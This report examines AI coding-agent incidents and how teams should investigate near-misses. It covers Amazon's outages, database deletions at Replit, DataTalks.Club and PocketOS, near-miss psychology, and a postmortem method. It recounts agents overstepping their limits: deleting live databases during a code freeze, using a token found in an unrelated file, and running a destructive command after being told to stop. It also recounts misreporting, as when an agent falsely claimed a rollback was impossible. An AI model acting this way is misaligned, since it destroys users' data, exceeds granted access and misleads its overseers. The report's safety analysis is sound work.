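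Amazon calls the interruption brief and attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that granted broader permissions than it should have. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an agent may still be more likely than a person to respond to a problem by deleting a live environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but this does not establish that mistakes are equally common with and without them.

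Employees told the newspaper about an earlier sign, a disruption a few months before that centred on another Amazon AI tool. In both cases the tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the changes, although a second approval was normal practice. One senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but only after they had happened.

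Amazon first told the Financial Times that the earlier event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without reaching AWS customers. The earlier event would then have been closer to a near-miss, exposing the missing approval before any customer noticed.

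The harm in December was small because the deletion affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions and did not affect stored customer data. Amazon reports that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It still made peer review compulsory for production access, which is the right response to an event that could have been much worse.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online store had four severe incidents in one week in early March, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV describes two of them, citing Business Insider's reporting on internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Q, the company's AI coding assistant, was part of the cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation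 and approval process.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the trend's features. It reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

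Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that it introduced no new approval rule for engineers who work with AI tools. The company blames its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have.

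These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Business Insider reported a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covers one week's outages. A change is also AI-assisted if an engineer writes every line but acts on an AI tool's advice, so Amazon can truthfully deny that AI wrote the code even if AI tools were involved.

The dispute over approvals is harder to resolve. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes extra reviews for critical changes to about 335 important systems. Those reviews are consistent with Amazon's denial if they apply to every critical change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. The reported rule about senior approval contradicts the denial, unless the note described a plan that never took effect. The deleted reference to AI doesn't settle the dispute, because someone may have removed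 it for being embarrassing or for being wrong.

The note could not have served as a warning of the March outages, because the company prepared it for a meeting held after them. The earlier incidents in the trend might have been warnings, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone had connected them before the outages.

The missing approvals are a more specific sign. Some of the failures happened where a rule requiring two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed, according to an extract from Business Insider's report in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. AWS had found the same weakness in December and fixed it there. Less than three months later, a change to the store reportedly went live without formal approval, this time affecting checkout instead of a spending report. Amazon says AWS had no part in the March outages, so the store's engineers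 may not have heard what AWS learned in December.

### Three deleted databases

**Replit, July 2025.** Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had ignored instructions that, according to SaaStr, included eleven warnings in capital letters.

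More importantly, Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this, but Replit must have known how its own product worked. In an undated thread on Replit's user forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a new user asks how to protect live data during an update and is told that Replit has no direct way to separate the databases.

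After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. Replit had already launched a feature, described in Neon's *Replit App History*, that returns both code and data to an earlier version, and Lemkin got the data back. The app was a demonstration, and heise online puts the loss at about 100 hours of work. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the loss could have been permanent.

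According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive said the company had worked over the weekend to start separating development and production databases. Replit's current documentation describes that separation as standard.

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a failure at DataTalks.Club in February 2026 that had several warnings within a single project. Grigorev runs an online platform for data courses and manages it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file.

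Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same set-up. The coding agent, Claude Code, advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. On the evening of 26 February he started work on a new computer that didn't have the state file, Terraform's record of the existing system, so Terraform began to build a duplicate. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why it was there and stopped the process.

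That was a near-miss, and the clean-up after it led to the serious failure. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and fetched the old state file from his previous computer. The agent loaded this file, which listed the live platform, and announced that it would run the command that deletes everything listed in the file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups.

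Grigorev teaches Terraform, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so lack of expertise was not the problem. AWS support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev made the safety changes himself. He now keeps backups outside Terraform, restores one automatically every night to check that it works, and runs destructive commands by hand.

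In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, explains that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a password. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and sent the request using an access token (a password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

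The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records and emails.

Railway had known about the danger of accidental deletion. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* had earlier described a 48-hour period in which customers could undo a deletion. But as Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, this protection covered Railway's dashboard but not its API, the interface that other programs use. Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

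Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. He argues that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, a customer could easily create a dangerous token without realising it.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, within about three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now also delays deleting backups.

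### Incidents that were also near-misses

All three deletions were incidents, because people lost work or could not use a service. They were also near-misses for the permanent loss of the data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) observe in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that in each case instructions failed to stop the agent, but a layer it could not reach saved the data.

Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a fire in a data centre, so its backup was a deliberate barrier against permanent loss. For PocketOS, the recovery was mostly luck, because Crane didn't know whether that backup would help, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him. If Crane recorded the event only as an outage with full recovery, he would miss the fact that his company had no recent backup of its own.

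### Could the later victims have learned from the earlier ones?

The Replit deletion was reported seven months before Grigorev lost his database, and he published his own account about seven weeks before the PocketOS deletion. Some lessons from the earlier incidents would have helped in the later ones, but others did not apply.

| Precaution | Would it have helped DataTalks.Club? | Would it have helped PocketOS? |
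|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases | No, because the agent was working on the live system | Not on its own, because the token gave access to the live system |
| A person's approval before each deletion | Perhaps not, because Grigorev saw the command and thought it was right | Probably, if the request had identified the live database |
| A recent backup that the agent cannot delete | Yes, although the service would still have gone down | Yes, although the service would still have gone down |

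The backup is the only precaution that would clearly have helped both. Kaya and colleagues provide some experimental support for it. They ran scripts that made 22 kinds of mistake, where applicable, on four database systems. The minimum backups that the systems' makers recommend recovered every lost row that the researchers had set out to protect.

A provider's fix can protect customers who have never heard of the failure that prompted it. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began giving users a separate development database. But that change did not protect customers of Railway, where a single API request could still destroy a live volume nine months later.

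Crane lists several earlier failures of Cursor, the coding tool he used. In one, from December 2025, the agent ran further commands after a user had told it not to run anything. That report should have made any Cursor user doubt that written instructions were enough to stop the agent. But Crane published the list after he lost his own database, and such reports are easier to find once you know what to search for.

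### Warnings that came to nothing

OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026 and decided not to stop an evaluation, and a serious breach of another company followed in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since written that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of those signals could have prompted an earlier response. The caveat about hindsight applies to every case here, because anyone who works backwards from a failure will probably find a warning.

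Suppose there are ten kinds of warning sign, such as a skipped review or a password that grants too much access, and each is present in 30% of software teams whether or not a failure is coming. If the signs are independent, the chance that a team has none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An investigator would therefore find at least one sign in about 97% of both the teams that failed and the teams that didn't.

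Even a genuine warning is usually not followed by a serious failure. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 teams let an agent delete live data, and that six of them lose a database within a year, while none of the other teams do. Then 99.8% of the teams with the warning had no failure. Limiting the agent's permissions would still be worthwhile if it cost each team less than one five-hundredth of the damage from a lost database.

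A few of the harmless cases are public. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, an undated thread on Replit's forum, a user mentions in passing that the agent deleted a database and that the data was recoverable. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes an account from an executive at CodeRabbit, a code-review company, of AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed the company's live database. Nobody knows how many similar events occur for each public failure.

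Hindsight is less of a problem when a warning identifies a specific path to harm that someone could have checked beforehand. Before April 2026, anyone could have tested whether Railway's API deleted a spare volume immediately, just as anyone could have measured the gap between the helicopter route and the landing path near Washington. A "trend of incidents" is much harder to check because it depends on which incidents people group together. The Microsoft 365 outage showed that a lack of warnings does not mean a system is safe.

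The public cases therefore show that certain paths to failure exist and, for the three databases, which safeguard finally worked. They can't show how often a warning leads to a serious failure, or whether AI tools have made such failures more common.

Kaya and colleagues recreated a danger much like the one at PocketOS to measure how often it led to trouble. They gave agents limited permissions and left an administrator's password in a database table. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), but mostly because they seldom came across it. When they did see it, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in four of 34. These are small models that can run on local hardware, so the rates for the much larger models behind commercial coding agents could be higher or lower.

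## Why do near-misses often make people feel safer?

In several experiments, people treated a near-miss as a success and took more risk afterwards. A team that almost lost a database table may likewise become less careful. Other studies have found more caution after a near-miss, and the response seems to depend largely on whether people notice the part that luck played.

### Luck gets the same credit as success

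In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. This narrower definition includes change 401 in the invented example but excludes a deletion that a required test rejects.

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Ratings after a near-miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes evidence of the same bias in how pilots think about close calls.

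If software teams behave this way, the manager who decided that nobody had to open database files will get as much credit after change 401 as after the 400 clean changes before it, and the rule will probably stay as it is.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near-misses affect people's choices between a safer and a riskier option. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. In another task, students entered each day's operations for a payoff and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option, and they perceived less risk.

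### Feeling safer without changing the estimate

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered the explanation that people might sensibly lower that estimate, since a near-miss is one more occasion on which nothing failed.

They therefore distinguish felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, from calculated risk, which is the probability someone would work out from the data. They speculate that felt risk comes from association, so a situation that resembles one that ended well feels safe regardless of the calculated risk.

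Suppose a developer knows that one database change in 50 goes wrong. After a few near-misses, the developer may still quote that figure but let an agent alter the live database unsupervised. Repeating the figure to the developer would then do little good. Dillon reaches a similar conclusion about hurricane warnings in *Close encounters*, where people with different near-miss experiences respond differently to the same facts.

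Expertise may not do much to stop near-misses from making people feel safer. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a later study of floods and hurricanes by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. Participants who had a near-miss with flood damage chose less flood insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate for the next one. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters showed this pattern, as did the general public.

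### Two reports on change 401

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that whether a near-miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. People who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise.

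A report on change 401 could produce either interpretation. One version might read:

> Code review stopped a faulty database change before release. The team lost no data, and the service ran without interruption. This was the first such problem in 401 changes.

Another might read:

> A change that would have deleted a table that was still in use passed every required check. A reviewer noticed the deletion only because they happened to open the file. Reverting the change would not have restored the table.

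Every sentence in both versions is true. Someone who reads only the first version will probably conclude that review works, because that version omits that nobody was required to open the file. If a required test had rejected the deletion, the first version would need only a small correction and the second would be false. The wording should therefore depend on what stopped the change, not on how worried the writer wants readers to be.

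Even a near-miss report that stresses a team's vulnerability may not make the team unusually careful. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) summarises the research as showing that people who hear about a near-miss that exposed their vulnerability take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near-miss. They take more precautions than people who hear a reassuring report, but perhaps only because the reassuring report makes people less careful than before.

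People also differ in how they interpret near-misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how inclined a person is to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. The scores helped predict how people responded to a near-miss in a disaster scenario. Two engineers could therefore read the same account of change 401 and disagree about whether the team has a problem.

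### How a warning becomes routine

When a warning keeps recurring and nothing goes wrong, people may stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the normalisation of deviance and traces it through the loss of two NASA space shuttles. Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. Columbia broke apart in 2003 because insulating foam had struck it during launch, and foam had come loose on earlier flights too.

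Vaughan explains how engineers came to accept this damage. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, they became convinced that they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded what they had accepted, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to recur. Eventually some damage was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each safe return strengthened that belief.

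The shuttle had made 24 launches without a failure before the Challenger accident. If every launch carried the same risk, that record ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that NASA took growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". NASA has said that people reasoned similarly before the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Two earlier programmes had filled their spacecraft with pure oxygen and had no fires, so many people believed that Apollo would have none either.

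According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the shuttle's erosion and foam problems, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis. Once the engineers had judged the damage acceptable, each higher level of review built on that judgement. Schedule pressure also made it hard to stop for an ambiguous problem, although NASA did ground the shuttle for clear dangers such as a cracked fuel duct.

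Something similar could happen with a coding agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to open a file outside its project, and a permission limit blocks it each time. A developer investigates the first attempt and finds nothing serious. By the twentieth, developers see the message as normal, and somebody may widen the permission to get rid of it. Logging all 20 attempts wouldn't necessarily prevent this. NASA began recording every anomaly and analysing trends after Challenger, but its staff still came to accept the foam damage.

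Vaughan's account begins with two disasters, so it can't show how often accepting a known fault leads to disaster. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, and NASA could not have stopped flying every time one did.

### Checking a machine that rarely fails

A long period without incidents may also make people less likely to catch faults. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people two tasks to do by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. They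 did much better when monitoring the gauges was their only task, so complacency seems to depend on workload as well as trust.

Code review provides little feedback to correct this. Suppose ten reviewers split 200 changes a week, and one change in 400 is dangerous. Each reviewer will see a dangerous change only about once every 20 weeks, so a reviewer who stops reading carefully for ten weeks will probably miss nothing dangerous and may conclude that careful reading was unnecessary.

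The evidence on people who supervise coding agents is consistent with complacency but doesn't establish it. In several settings, people now review each change less closely, but they also have far more changes to review. Many of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed wanted to review more thoroughly than they did, which suggests they were short of time rather than too trusting of the code.

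The remedy depends on why reviewers skim. Giving them fewer changes to read would help if they are short of time, but complacent reviewers might skim anyway. Researchers could distinguish these causes by giving reviewers the same amount of code, varying how reliable the agent's earlier changes were, and planting a fault near the end.

Visible damage may restore some caution. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how operators ran NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identifies four aspects of their work that were sensitive to perceived risk, including how far the rover travelled and how often they used its autonomous driving. A near-miss leaves no visible damage, so the day after change 401, the table is still there and the service looks the same as before.

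### Do the findings hold elsewhere?

Dillon and Tinsley worked on most of the experiments that found that near-misses reassure people, so independent evidence is particularly useful. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013) is the independent study closest to software, and it partly contradicts their findings. In its first experiment, people who had a near-miss were more likely to choose a safer response, at least when the options described what they stood to gain. The second experiment described only possible losses. People asked to recall an attack that had destroyed data were the most likely to choose safely, followed by those asked to recall a near-miss and then those asked to recall a false alarm.

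That order makes sense if people take a near-miss as partly a warning and partly a false alarm. In security, people may also readily imagine an attacker trying again, so a near-miss feels more like something that almost happened. A mistake by a coding agent has no attacker behind it, and it is unclear which results would apply.

Field studies are mixed too. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm safety, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near-miss and some in which they became less cautious. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. In California, by contrast, residents who had no substantial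 damage from the Loma Prieta earthquake tended to expect little harm from later threats, according to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*.

The best field evidence on organisations comes from airlines. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses that gave no clear sign of danger. This matches the laboratory finding that people's response to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it, though Dillon and Tinsley also ran the original experiments.

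Madsen also studied problems during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near-misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, and reporting improved when it put safety ahead of other goals, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). If software teams are similar, the periods with the fewest reported near-misses could include some of the most dangerous.

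People may also fail to learn from a near-miss because they don't recognise it as one. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses and found that only 33% correctly identified a near-miss, while 42% took it for a hazard and 17% for an adverse event. Mislabelling a near-miss is different from feeling reassured by it, but either could leave a missing barrier unfixed.

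### When reassurance is justified

Feeling safer after a near-miss can be reasonable. Sandman argues that the right reaction depends on what people already know. Safety specialists tend to assume that a fairly steady share of near-misses turn into accidents, so they take more near-misses to mean more danger. Other employees may not know that share. If a storage tank has "almost exploded" hundreds of times without exploding, they can reasonably suspect that it was never very close.

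A near-miss can justify either more concern or less, depending on what the software team already knows. If the team knows that its barriers miss 10% of dangerous changes, a near-miss that doubles its estimate of how often such changes arrive should also double its estimate of serious failures. Suppose instead that the team knows nothing about its barriers, but has such a long record of dangerous changes that one more barely alters its estimate of how often they arrive. If the team initially considered every failure rate for the barriers equally likely, one successful catch lowers the expected rate from a half to a third. The estimated rate of serious failures then falls too, so some reassurance is correct.

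This calculation uses only the fact that somebody caught the change, but the team also knows that the catch was largely luck. A catch by a compulsory test that works as designed is better evidence of safety, particularly once the test has a track record. If the test has stopped 59 dangerous deletions and missed none, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such deletions.

That confidence applies only to the kind of fault the barrier has faced. Sandman notes that every nurse has at some point broken infection-control rules without anyone becoming infected, and may conclude that the rules are forgiving. That lesson, learned from milder germs, could have been deadly with Ebola, which two nurses in Dallas caught from a patient in 2014. Similarly, a reviewer who has skimmed hundreds of wording changes without trouble has learned little about whether it is safe to skim a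 database change.

People can also overreact. Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to one version of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of near-misses makes an accident overdue. If the events are independent, the run doesn't make an accident any more likely. Caution also has drawbacks. During the Ebola scare, several passengers with flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa had to leave their planes, and all had tested negative by the time Sandman wrote.

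For the software team, an overreaction might be a rule that a senior engineer must spend 15 minutes reviewing every change. At 200 changes a week, that would take 50 hours. Applying the rule only to database changes would take less than an hour and a half and still cover the kind of change that nearly caused the loss. The broader rule would also fill the engineers' week with reviews that find nothing, making them more likely to skim the next dangerous change.

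## How should a team investigate a near-miss and decide what to change?

After change 401, the team has to work out how a table deletion got past every required check, and choose a fix that doesn't depend on somebody happening to open a file. Software companies usually do this in a written review called a postmortem.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on running large services, recommends making these reviews blameless. Reviewers assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google argues that people who fear punishment hide problems, and a near-miss is especially easy to hide because nothing broke. In one example, an engineer released a change that took down a critical service, reversed it within four minutes and received two bonuses from colleagues. Google credits its reviews with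 reducing outages, but gives no figures for comparison.

For change 401, the team should thank the reviewer and ask the developer for help rather than an apology. It should be just as wary of blaming the AI tool, because "the agent made a mistake" may be true but explains as little as "the developer was careless".

### Which near-misses deserve an investigation

A team that ships 200 changes a week can't hold a long review every time a test fails. Google tells its teams to decide beforehand which events require a review, and its usual triggers include any loss of data and any release that an on-call engineer has to roll back. In slides presented at SRE MUC Meetup (2023), a Google engineer extended this to near-misses: a team should write a review if luck kept the event from meeting its criteria, so change 401 qualifies.

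That test is less helpful when a designed barrier stopped the fault, so the team needs a finer rule. The team can just log events that could have caused only minor, reversible harm, such as a misspelt name that breaks a build. For other events, someone counts the dependable barriers between the fault and serious harm, including the one that stopped it, and checks whether the team has seen this kind of fault before.

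| Dependable barriers | Familiar fault | New kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full investigation | Full investigation |
| One | Short review | Full investigation |
| Two or more | Log it | Short review |

Change 401 had no dependable barrier, so the team investigates it fully, no matter how often such events occur. If a fault returns after the team thought it was fixed, the team treats it as new because the fix has failed.

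A barrier is dependable only if someone has tested it recently. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, the control the user relied on worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool, so they didn't load when it edited files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups. Yan chose well-documented episodes, so the counts don't show how common such gaps are.

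Suppose the team has 30 potentially serious near-misses a month. It fully investigates two, at two days each, spends an hour on each of six others and logs the remaining 22. It also spends an hour on each of two randomly picked logged events, in case the first judgement was wrong. This takes about five working days a month. The team has to use its judgement to set the thresholds for each level of review, and it should change them to review more events if the randomly picked ones turn out worse than they looked.

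### Step 1: Make the system safe and keep the evidence

The team blocks the release and checks that the deletion hasn't already run somewhere else. It also pauses the agent's database changes, though wording changes can continue.

Cutting off an agent's access is safer than telling it to stop. In one of Yan's episodes, a user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then, without checking for unsaved work, ran a destructive command to reverse its edits.

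Next, the team copies the evidence, preferably the same day. It can't rely on rerunning the request later, because a model can answer the same prompt differently and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need. For change 401, the main items are:

- the change, the developer's request and the test results
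- the agent's transcript, with its commands, their output and any written reasoning
- the exact model version, its settings and its standing instructions
- the tools, passwords and permissions that the agent and the release system had

Suppliers may not keep transcripts for long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that it normally stores nothing for some customers with special agreements. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as approvals and documented safeguards. For change 401, these records might show who decided that reviewers could skip database files, and why.

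### Step 2: Reconstruct what happened

The investigator builds a timeline and, as Yan did, keeps apart what people report, what the logs show and what the investigator infers.

Suppose the timeline for change 401 shows that a developer asked the agent to remove an old voucher feature from the shop. The agent searched the shop's main code, found nothing else that used the voucher table and added an instruction to delete the table. But the refund service still read that table, and its code was in a separate repository that the agent couldn't open. The tests covered only the main code. In its summary, the agent described the change as removing unused voucher code, which sounded harmless.

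Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, such as missing information or excessive access. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind. In this case, the missing repository was a contextual factor, and the agent's cognitive error was to treat "I found no use of this table" as "nothing uses this table".

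The agent's written reasoning can help locate such an error, but it is only a lead, because a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer.

It also helps to ask why the problem appeared now and not earlier. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, required this question in reviews of a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. For change 401, the answer might be that the agent had never before deleted a table that another service used.

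### Can an AI tool do the investigating?

Alex Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic who keeps its Claude models running, says AI tools are fast at collecting evidence but less reliable at explaining it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London conference in March 2026, he describes asking Claude about a burst of server errors on New Year's Eve. Within a few database queries, Claude found about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images and linked them to some 4,000 accounts created in the same way. Claude concluded that this was fraud, while Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

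Claude did worse with a different, recurring failure. Its servers save intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When the cache fails, the servers redo that work, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie showed Claude the graph, it concluded that request volume had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers. It mistook correlation for causation, since the cache failure had caused both the extra requests and the errors. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions fixed this case, but Palcuie expects the same kind of mistake in other situations.

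An AI investigator could make a similar mistake about change 401. If the supplier had updated the model the day before, it might blame the update. The team could check by giving the old version of the model the same request several times in a copy of the system. If the old version also deletes the table, the update wasn't necessary for the model's mistake.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) offers a more favourable view of AI reasoning. In this field study, a coding agent's diagnoses of live database problems were largely sound, and missing access limited it more than poor reasoning did. The agent still made a false start on every problem that depended on several processes running at once, usually because it couldn't see the evidence needed to settle the question. The evidence here is limited to a single study and Palcuie's examples from one company, but both suggest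 that an agent may settle too early on a plausible cause. The study also suggests that better access, which should be read-only, would help the agent recover.

In *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on reliability engineering, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis cut the average time to contain an incident by 10% in controlled comparisons. Faster containment helps during an outage, but it doesn't establish that the explanation in the later review is correct, and accuracy is harder to measure than speed.

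A team can sensibly let an AI tool gather logs and draft the timeline while a person decides what caused what. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat the review as official until people have resolved every todo. This also helps with later work, because an AI tool may read the review and repeat its errors.

### Step 3: Ask what stopped it

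Google's review template has a section on where the team got lucky, and the reviewer's unplanned catch belongs there.

The team can use its own records to estimate how lucky it was. Suppose reviewers opened the database file in five of the ten earlier database changes. The best estimate is that half of such deletions would get through, even if everyone who opens the file spots the problem. With only ten cases, the true share of changes in which reviewers open the file could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even 81% is too low for a barrier that protects live data.

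### Step 4: Estimate the worst credible outcome and count the barriers left

The worst credible outcome is what would probably have happened without the lucky catch, assuming no further coincidences. It is best to write this down before discussing how little harm occurred. Yan rated what each agent's action could have led to before rating the actual damage, to reduce the influence of hindsight.

A fault tree helps with the count. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) traces this method to Bell Laboratories in 1962. The investigator puts the outcome to avoid at the top and breaks it down into the events that could produce it. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For the team to lose the voucher table permanently, all of these must be true:

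- A change contains the deletion, because the agent misjudged the table or the developer requested the wrong thing.
- No test rejects the change.
- No reviewer notices the deletion.
- The release system has permission to delete the table.
- The team can't restore the table from a backup.

The first line contains an OR gate, and an AND gate joins the five lines, so the table is permanently lost only if all five are true. Three were true in change 401: the deletion was present, no test covered it, and the release system had permission. If reviewers miss half of such deletions and restoring an untested backup fails one time in five, the chance of permanently losing the table was 10%.

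A bow-tie diagram extends the fault tree by adding what happens after the central event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes preventive barriers on one side of that event and barriers that limit the damage on the other. If the central event is the deletion, this team's only barrier for limiting the damage is its backup.

### Why a single "root cause" misleads

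The AND gate also shows why naming one root cause is misleading. The table would have been safe if the agent had seen the refund service's code, if a test had covered that service, or if the release system had lacked permission. The facts don't justify choosing one cause, so the choice can depend on the investigator, who may blame the agent out of distrust of AI tools or blame the review to get a quick fix.

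Sometimes a single problem turns out to be several. After users complained about Claude's answers in August 2025, Anthropic's engineers eventually found three separate bugs, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A loss can also occur when every component is working properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes. In change 401, the tests ran correctly and the release system would have done what the team had set it up to do.

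A long list of contributing factors may leave a team unsure where to start. Wu sorts causes by role. A trigger starts the problem, an amplifier lets it spread, and a concealer keeps people from noticing it. For change 401, the trigger was the agent's conclusion that nothing used the table. The amplifier was a release system that could delete any table immediately. The concealers were tests that left out the refund service and a summary that made the change sound harmless.

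Wu found that every recurrence in the personal-assistant system followed a fix that addressed only the trigger. Agents and people will keep finding new ways to make a wrong change, but there are far fewer permissions and tests, and the team controls them.

### Step 5: Search the earlier changes for the same fault

The team should search all 400 earlier changes for any that removed something because the agent found no use of it in the main code. A deleted setting or file could cause the same trouble as a deleted table.

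First, the team should run the search on change 401. That change certainly has the fault, so if the search doesn't flag it, an empty result for the other changes doesn't show that they are free of the fault. Wu describes a backup that failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system silently blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal.

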